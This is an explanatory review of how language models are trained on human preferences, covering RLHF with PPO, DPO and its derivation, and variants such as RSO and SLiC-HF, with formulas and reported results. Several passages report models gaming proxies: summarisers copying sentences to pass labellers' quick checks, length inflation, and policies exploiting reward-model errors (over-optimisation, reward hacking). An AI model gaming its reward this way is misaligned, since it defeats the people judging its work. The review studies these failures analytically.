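# From RLHF to DPO and its variants: how methods for training language models on preferences were modified, 2022–2026

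## How models were trained on human preferences before 2023

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent but doesn't make it useful, since a plausible continuation of a question can be another question. Preference training is a later stage meant to make the model more useful. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these judgements to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people chose.

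Until 2023, the usual way to train language models on human preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns human judgements into a scoring function and then trains the model to score well. In May 2023, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removed both the separate scoring function and the reinforcement learning, and dozens of variants followed. These variants mostly keep one part of RLHF's mathematics and change another, and several of the faults they try to fix were already visible in RLHF.

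### From simulated robots to summaries

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so someone has to be able to write down the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, studied tasks where that is hard. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people give comparisons more consistently. They trained a neural network to predict the choices and used its predictions as the reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips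 from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human preferences to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After 60,000 comparisons, the summarisation models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, but not to those from a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the models had learned to pass that test.

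In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, length differences explained about a third of the gap between training on feedback and training on imitation.

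### The pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from writing summaries to following instructions of all kinds. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT, whose training pipeline became standard.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Later stages start from the resulting model and measure how far its output probabilities move from those of a frozen copy, called the reference model.

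Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. Each ranking gives a set of pairwise comparisons (36 for nine answers), and each comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. These labels are noisy. Two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single labeller to limit cost.

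The pairs then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). To get from numbers to preferences RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and the other 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

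Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 if not. Widening the gap to 5 raises the predicted probability to 0.993 and brings the loss close to zero. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap still reduces it even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Christiano and colleagues had guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but the InstructGPT loss has no such allowance. The loss also assumes that every answer has a place on a single scale of quality, so that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences are sometimes circular.

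Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training is now called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y for prompt x. With π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to maximise

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same answers of the log-ratio log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The number β sets how much that divergence costs. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the log-ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer forfeits 0.23 of its reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned. (The objective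 has an exact solution on paper, and DPO starts from it.)

In practice, RLHF used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, to approximately maximize its training objective. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (Srivastava and Aggarwal, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, 2025).

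1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the KL penalty takes something off at every token.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates from the unfinished text how much reward to expect. The amount by which the outcome beats or misses that estimate is the advantage.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.

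PPO is distinguished by its limit on how much each update can change the policy. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability before the update. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, it clips this ratio so that moving it outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε brings no gain, where ε is a small number fixed in advance. Without the clip, a single update could change the policy far too much. The clip restrains each update relative to a recent version of the policy, unlike the KL penalty, which restrains the whole run relative to the reference model.

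Labellers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (± 3 points), and 71% (± 4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but Ouyang and colleagues found much the same results with prompts sent to GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The training somewhat reduced performance on standard language benchmarks, but mixing ordinary text prediction back into it recovered most of the loss.

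### Win rates

Figures like that 85% are win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate means little unless the reader knows who judged the answers and which model was the opponent. Most charts in the InstructGPT paper use human labellers as judges and the 175-billion-parameter model from the supervised stage as the opponent.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so later research relied heavily on language models as judges. A common test is AlpacaEval, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and corrects. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to each instruction. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and 50% means the two models are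 rated equally.

The judge is biased toward long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers; when they told it to be as detailed as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long. After this correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same two requests.

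Controlling for length also raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The correction removes only part of the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied a single model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for answers of different lengths. A gap of a few points between two training methods may therefore be partly due to length, even after the correction.

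### Offline and on-policy data

Offline data exist before training begins and often come from other models, while on-policy data are generated by the policy itself as it trains. In RLHF, PPO always learns from on-policy answers, but the comparisons used to train the reward model may be offline. The reward model then has to score answers unlike any it was trained on.

When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test on text. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on comparisons collected throughout training 71% of the time over the one trained on comparisons collected before training. For simple style tasks, such as making a passage sound positive, there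 was no real difference, perhaps because those tasks need so little data that outdated comparisons do no harm.

Collecting labels during training is inconvenient, so Stiennon and colleagues alternated between labelling large batches and retraining. A method that drops PPO and learns only from a fixed set of pairs also loses the new answers the model generates during training. Raheja and Pochhi describe the risk as one of coverage. If the dataset contains no good answer of a certain kind, nothing in training steers the model towards one.

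### Why people looked for alternatives

The most serious complaint was that the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained against it for long enough exploits its errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed this effect with human judges. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

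Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a setup where nobody had to pay for labels. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled 100,000 pairs, on which smaller proxy reward models trained. A policy then trained against a proxy while the gold model kept the true score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

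R = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score climbs, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and then falls, while the proxy's own score goes on rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold scores, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons a reward model barely beat chance.

The KL penalty protected against over-optimisation less than one might expect. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the peak score. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be sensitive to settings. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, which made the test easier than one using human contractors. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct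 Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods of DPO's type, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Training was also fiddly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments they added a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% a step to reach a target divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their largest policy, partly because training 175-billion-parameter ones could be unstable. Raheja and Pochhi call PPO "notoriously unstable". That was a common reputation, though it may be a little strong in general, since Gao and colleagues got smooth curves with mostly default settings.

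PPO is also resource-intensive because it needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function at once. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, as large as the policy, because sharing one let early updates damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way took about 320 GPU-days. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computation needed for pretraining, a minor addition for a company that had just built GPT-3. But it used about twelve times the computation of the supervised stage, which was a larger addition for anyone who started with someone else's pretrained model.

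## Direct Preference Optimization (May 2023)

PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error, although its objective has an exact solution. The formula for that solution predates DPO, but it contains a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute for a language model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula to find the reward for which a given policy is best. This turned the last two stages of RLHF into supervised learning on preference pairs.

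### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt x, both terms of the RLHF objective fit into a single average:

maximise E( r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

Dividing by −β gives something to minimise instead, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

minimise E( log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) )

The bottom of that fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, called the partition function Z(x), makes it one:

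Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π\* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and one has a reward one point higher. The best policy makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

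Z(x) is infeasible to compute exactly because it requires the reward of every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

### The reward as a log-ratio

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any reward function is therefore β times the log-ratio of its own best policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it drops out of the difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

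P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β · log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Neither the reward nor the impossible sum is left. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in the place of π\* and minimised the same kind of loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

L_DPO = −E( log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) )

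Here E is an average over the pairs in the dataset. β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the answer's implicit reward, and the margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. DPO trains a reward model in the usual way, except that the reward model is built out of the policy, and by construction the policy is already the best one for that reward. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this double role.

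Rewards of DPO's form can express everything an ordinary reward model can, as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences it predicts nor its optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards that differ only by such a function contains exactly one reward of DPO's form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

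For each pair, DPO training needs each answer's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model. The policy generates no text during training, and DPO uses only two of the four networks that PPO needs. The loss takes about ten lines of code. The paper's default settings were a β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 1e-6.

β is no longer an explicit cost, but it does the same job. A prediction of 73% for the labeller's choice requires a margin of 1. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios must be 10 apart to produce it, and with β at 0.5 only 2 apart. A larger β thus lets the policy fit the same labels while staying closer to the reference model.

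Other groups were also trying to avoid reinforcement learning around this time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of their methods. SLiC-HF raises the chosen answer's log-probability until it exceeds the rejected answer's by a set amount. RRHF trains on several ranked answers but still uses a reward model to rank them. Unlike these methods, DPO has a loss derived from RLHF's objective.

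### What an update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair, with r̂ for the implicit reward, is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

Each gradient descent step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero. If the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, the weight is 0.12. If it is 2 lower, the weight is 0.88, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

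The reference model is frozen and enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, the update would raise the log-probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one with constant strength. Rafailov and colleagues tested this under the name of unlikelihood training, and on summarisation it produced text that was mostly the word "when", repeated dozens of times. A log-probability can fall without limit, so continuing to lower it for rejected answers at constant strength eventually ruins the model. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin between the two answers grows, though it never reaches zero.

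### A pair in two states

A small example shows what the loss rewards. Take one preference pair, with β at 0.1, at two possible points in training.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen answer | +1 | −5 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | −1 | −20 |
| Margin | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | 0.550 | 0.818 |
| DPO loss | 0.598 | 0.201 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.450 | 0.182 |

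In state A, the policy is 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer and about a third as likely to give the rejected one, which is what most people would expect preference training to do. In state B, the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected answer is roughly 500 million times less likely. The loss in state B is a third of the loss in state A, so B is much better by DPO's measure.

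This happens because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +5 and −10 would give the same 0.201 as −5 and −20. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the two answers lose in state B goes to other answers. Those might be better than the chosen one or they might be nonsense, and the pair doesn't indicate which. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore caution that a policy can rank pairs correctly in DPO's sense without writing better answers. States like B occur in real training, for reasons discussed in the Cal-DPO paper of December 2024.

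### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The most controlled task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), fine-tuned on reviews, generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier labelled all six pairs for each opening, 150,000 in total. The classifier also supplied the true reward, so the experimenters could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since that version had a perfect reward model, its shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning itself.

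The summarisation experiment used the Reddit posts and human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At high temperatures, PPO's results fell to the level of the base GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone barely improved on the starting model. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's 26%.

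People also compared the two methods directly, and preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, to PPO's 58% of the time. This is based on 272 judgements by volunteers, nearly all of them students or recent graduates at Stanford, so sampling error alone is around six points in either direction. GPT-4's results for the same comparison depended on the wording of the prompt. DPO won 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concise summaries, but 47% with a simpler prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from people.

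Of the three experiments, the dialogue one provides the weakest comparison with PPO. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's chosen answers, and it matched or outperformed picking the best of 128 samples. But the only PPO model tested had been trained by someone else, and Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

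GPT-4, the judge, also made mistakes. One prompt asked for 7 plus 2, and the dataset's chosen answer was 11. The DPO model answered 9, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred 11 and called it correct.

DPO's win rate on dialogue fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that direct objectives only "change where the proxy appears".

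The experiments gave good evidence that DPO, a much simpler method, could match the PPO implementations people were then using on small models. They didn't show that DPO could match PPO at its best, and they hardly compared the two in dialogue.

### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but it starts from assumptions that real training only partly meets. Most of the later variants relax one of them.

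DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry model from RLHF, along with its weaknesses. Suppose people choose answer A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives A a reward one point higher than B's, and B a reward one point higher than C's, so it predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of rewards can reproduce all three figures, even though the preferences aren't circular. Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding the log-odds around such triangles of answers, which would total zero if Bradley-Terry held. They prove that a bigger model doesn't remove the resulting error.

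The sentiment experiment violated the Bradley-Terry assumption in another way. Its labels always favored the continuation that the classifier scored higher, whereas Bradley-Terry with finite rewards gives the other continuation some chance of being preferred. IPO (October 2023) drops the assumption because DPO can overfit to such deterministic labels.

DPO also needs data that cover the relevant answers. PPO estimates the KL penalty from fresh answers at every step, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for answers in the dataset, so its loss doesn't directly restrain the policy on other answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy. Global coverage means that, for some fixed C, no policy gives any answer more than C times the probability the reference model gives it. Online reinforcement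 learning needs this bound only for policies near the reference model.

Global coverage, taken literally, is unrealistic for long texts. With 10^470 possible answers, at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, so C would have to be correspondingly large. The problem is less severe in practice than the theorem suggests, because networks generalise from one answer to similar ones.

The source of the answers also matters. In the DPO paper's recipe, the reference model generates both answers in each pair, but two of the paper's three experiments reused public datasets whose answers came from other models. Where no suitable reference model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the model that had produced the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) criticises the original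 paper for leaving out the distribution that generated the answers. Rejection sampling optimisation (September 2023) addresses this by drawing training answers from an estimate of the best policy.

The derivation also uses a single β throughout, mostly for convenience. The partition function cancels as long as both answers in a pair share the same β, so it could vary between pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 elsewhere, and say they did no meaningful tuning. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best value depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ in quality, and they adjust β during training.

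The reference model is also fixed, and researchers disagree about how much its quality matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. In the formula for π\*, a reward gap of 1 with β at 0.1 shifts the log of the probability ratio between two answers by 10. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 12 on that scale, the best policy still favours it by 2. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can lower its loss while the model still favours the answer people rejected.

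That is true, but as they acknowledge, RLHF's best policy favours the same answer, and the algebra doesn't require the reference model to rank answers correctly. The fault therefore seems to lie in the objective that the two methods share. Their more practical worry is that DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows, so training may stall before the policy favours the chosen answer. ORPO and SimPO (both 2024) remove the reference model, and Pre-DPO (2025) replaces it with a model already trained on preferences.

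Finally, the formula for π\* assumes that the policy can take any shape, so that training can change one answer's probability relative to another's without affecting the rest. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when this assumption fails, DPO can lower the policy's average reward. In its example, a toy policy with only one adjustable number chooses among three answers with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Raising the middle answer's probability also lowers the best one's. If nearly all the data compare the middle answer with the worst, DPO raises the middle answer's probability, and the average reward ends up lower than before training. This happens even with unlimited data that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss. In the paper's tests on language models, it agreed with held-out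 human preferences more often than DPO did. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers and can separate answers far better than the toy policy, so it's unclear how often DPO lowers the average reward this way in practice.

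## Rejection sampling and the choice of training answers (September 2023)

DPO often trains on answers that other models wrote. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued that this is a statistical fault, because DPO estimates the best policy, π\*, and a distribution should be estimated from its own samples. Nobody can sample from π\* directly, because finding it is the purpose of training, so their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), uses a reward model to produce approximate samples.

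The argument is a little too strong. DPO's loss is a logistic regression. With unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a policy that can represent any distribution, it reaches the same solution wherever the pairs come from, as long as they cover every possible answer. But real datasets are small and real policies can't represent every distribution, so the fit is best near the training pairs. Pairs that resemble the answers of π\* therefore make the fit accurate for the kind of answers the finished model will give.

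### Sampling from the best policy

Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample. One draws from an easier distribution and throws away some of the draws, so that the ones left over occur in the right proportions. Here the easier distribution is the reference model. The best policy weights the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so the sampler should keep answers at a rate proportional to that factor. Scaling that rate so that the best answer always survives gives

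P(accept y) = exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest reward and Z(x) has cancelled again. RSO then works as follows.

1. The fine-tuned model writes 64 answers to a prompt.
2. A ranking model, trained on human preference pairs, compares each answer with a randomly chosen baseline answer. The log-odds that the answer beats the baseline become its reward.
3. The sampler goes through the answers and accepts each with the probability above. It removes the accepted answers from the pool, recalculates r_max for the rest, and repeats until it has eight.
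4. The eight answers form four pairs, and the ranking model labels the better answer in each.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO's loss or a similar one.

Suppose four answers have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02. If only the top answer is accepted, r_max falls to 1.5 and the other three go into the next round with probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. The best remaining answer always has a probability of 1, so every round accepts at least one. Liu and colleagues prove that the method samples exactly from the best policy for the ranking model's rewards as the number of candidates goes to infinity, so with 64 candidates it is an approximation.

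When β is very large, the sampler accepts every answer, so the result is a random selection of the fine-tuned model's answers. As β approaches zero, the sampler keeps only the eight highest-scoring answers, which is best-of-n selection. Meta's Llama 2 team also called this rejection sampling. Liu and colleagues objected that it relies too much on the reward model. They tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summarisation, and 0.5 worked best by the ranking model's own scores.

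### SLiC-HF and a common frame for the losses

RSO also drew on SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, introduced in the same month as DPO. Its loss for one pair is

L = max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ) − λ · log π(y_ref|x)

The first term is a hinge loss. If δ is 1 and the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 0.4, the loss is 0.6. Once the difference reaches 1, the loss is zero and the term no longer pushes the two answers apart. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that δ can also vary with the prompt, for example with the difference between the two answers' scores. The second term, weighted by λ, raises the probability of a target answer y_ref, either a human-written answer or the model's own top-ranked one. This term keeps the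 policy close to the starting model without keeping a copy of that model in memory.

Zhao and colleagues tested two sources of pairs on Reddit summaries. When they trained directly on human-labelled pairs from other models, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. Even the best checkpoint averaged 41 words, up from 24 before training. When the fine-tuned model wrote the answers and a ranking model labelled them, training converged reliably. They suspected that the other models' answers differed too much from their own model's, a problem close to the one RSO was meant to fix.

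People preferred summaries from the 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The SLiC-HF summaries were somewhat longer, and at equal lengths the two models did about equally well. The SLiC-HF model was also trained using an 11-billion-parameter ranking model.

To compare SLiC-HF with DPO, Liu and colleagues wrote both losses in terms of the same quantity. Let d be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and let γ be a positive number:

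DPO: −log σ( γ · d )

Hinge: max( 0, 1 − γ · d )

DPO uses the loss from logistic regression, while the hinge loss comes from support vector machines. Both are standard methods for sorting examples into two classes. When γ · d is 2, DPO's loss is 0.13 and still falling, while the hinge loss is zero whenever γ · d is at least 1. SLiC-HF's original loss uses plain log-probabilities instead of log-ratios, and its δ corresponds to 1/γ. Liu and colleagues added the reference model to make a hinge version of DPO.

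RSO also splits DPO's β into two settings. Its β controls how selective the sampler is, and γ controls how hard the loss pushes on each pair. The defaults were β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05.

### Results

The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on Reddit summaries and the helpfulness conversations from Anthropic's dataset. Liu and colleagues tried three losses with three sources of pairs. The table gives win rates for DPO's loss against the datasets' target answers.

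| Source of the pairs | Summaries, ranking model | Summaries, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs (DPO) | 84.4% | 67.7% | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuned model's answers | 88.6% | 69.0% | 85.1% | 39.6% |
| Rejection-sampled answers (RSO) | 92.4% | 71.9% | 86.9% | 41.0% |

The ranking model's scores are proxy rewards, and training was bound to raise them because the same model had labelled the new pairs. PaLM 2-L, a Google language model that was not used in the training, is a better judge, and it also rated RSO higher on both tasks.

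Most of the improvement on dialogue came from replacing the dataset's pairs with the model's own answers, labelled by the ranking model. As judged by PaLM 2-L, this added almost 16 points, and rejection sampling added 1.4 more. On summaries, the two steps added 1.3 and 2.8 points. The first step changes both the answers and the labeller, so these figures don't show how much of its benefit came from on-policy answers and how much from the ranking model.

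Human raters saw answers from all three versions and picked the best. On dialogue they chose RSO 31% of the time, the version trained on the fine-tuned model's plain samples 22%, and DPO 15%. On summaries the figures were 48%, 10% and 21%. For summaries, then, raters put the plain-sample version below DPO, although the ranking model and PaLM 2-L had both put it above. The same reversal occurred with the hinge version of DPO. Sampling from the model's own distribution doesn't seem to be enough by itself, at least for summaries.

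Liu and colleagues also trained a separate "gold" reward model on the same human preferences as the ranking model. Among the RSO summarisation policies, the one trained with SLiC-HF's original hinge loss scored highest with both reward models but lowest with PaLM 2-L, at 69.3%, against 71.9% with DPO's loss and 70.8% with the hinge version of DPO. Liu and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking, or exploiting a reward model's errors. A gold model trained on the same data offers little protection, since it can share those errors.

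Selecting answers with RSO worked better than training on all 64, and used far fewer pairs. RSO's four pairs per prompt gave a win rate of 71.9%, as judged by PaLM 2-L. Pairing all 64 answers at random and labelling the 32 pairs gave 68.8%, no real improvement on the 68.5% from eight answers sampled without rejection. A knockout tournament among all 64, which produces 63 pairs and so includes the better answers more often, reached 71.1%, less than a point below RSO. Adding a tournament to RSO raised the proxy score from 92.4% to 93.4% but left the PaLM 2-L win rate about the same.

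RSO's advantage over DPO on summaries shrank when the policy was enlarged to 11 billion parameters, the same size as the ranking model. PaLM 2-L scored RSO at 86.0% and DPO at 85.0%. On dialogue the gap stayed wide, at 70.3% to 52.8%, so the ranking model's greater size relative to smaller policies can't fully explain RSO's gains there. Liu and colleagues did not compare RSO with PPO, saying they lacked expertise in RLHF.

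### Simpler ways to select answers

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n training, which fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring of its own answers. RAFT (Reward Ranked Fine-Tuning, 2023) can repeat this for several rounds. In the RSO experiments, a single round of RAFT won 53.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2-L on summaries and 25.0% on dialogue, far behind RSO on both but slightly ahead of DPO on dialogue. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar gap: their ranking model ranked summaries from best-of-eight training above human-written ones 65% of the time, compared with 86% for summaries from SLiC-HF. Best-of-n training discards the poor answers, so the model does not learn what to avoid.

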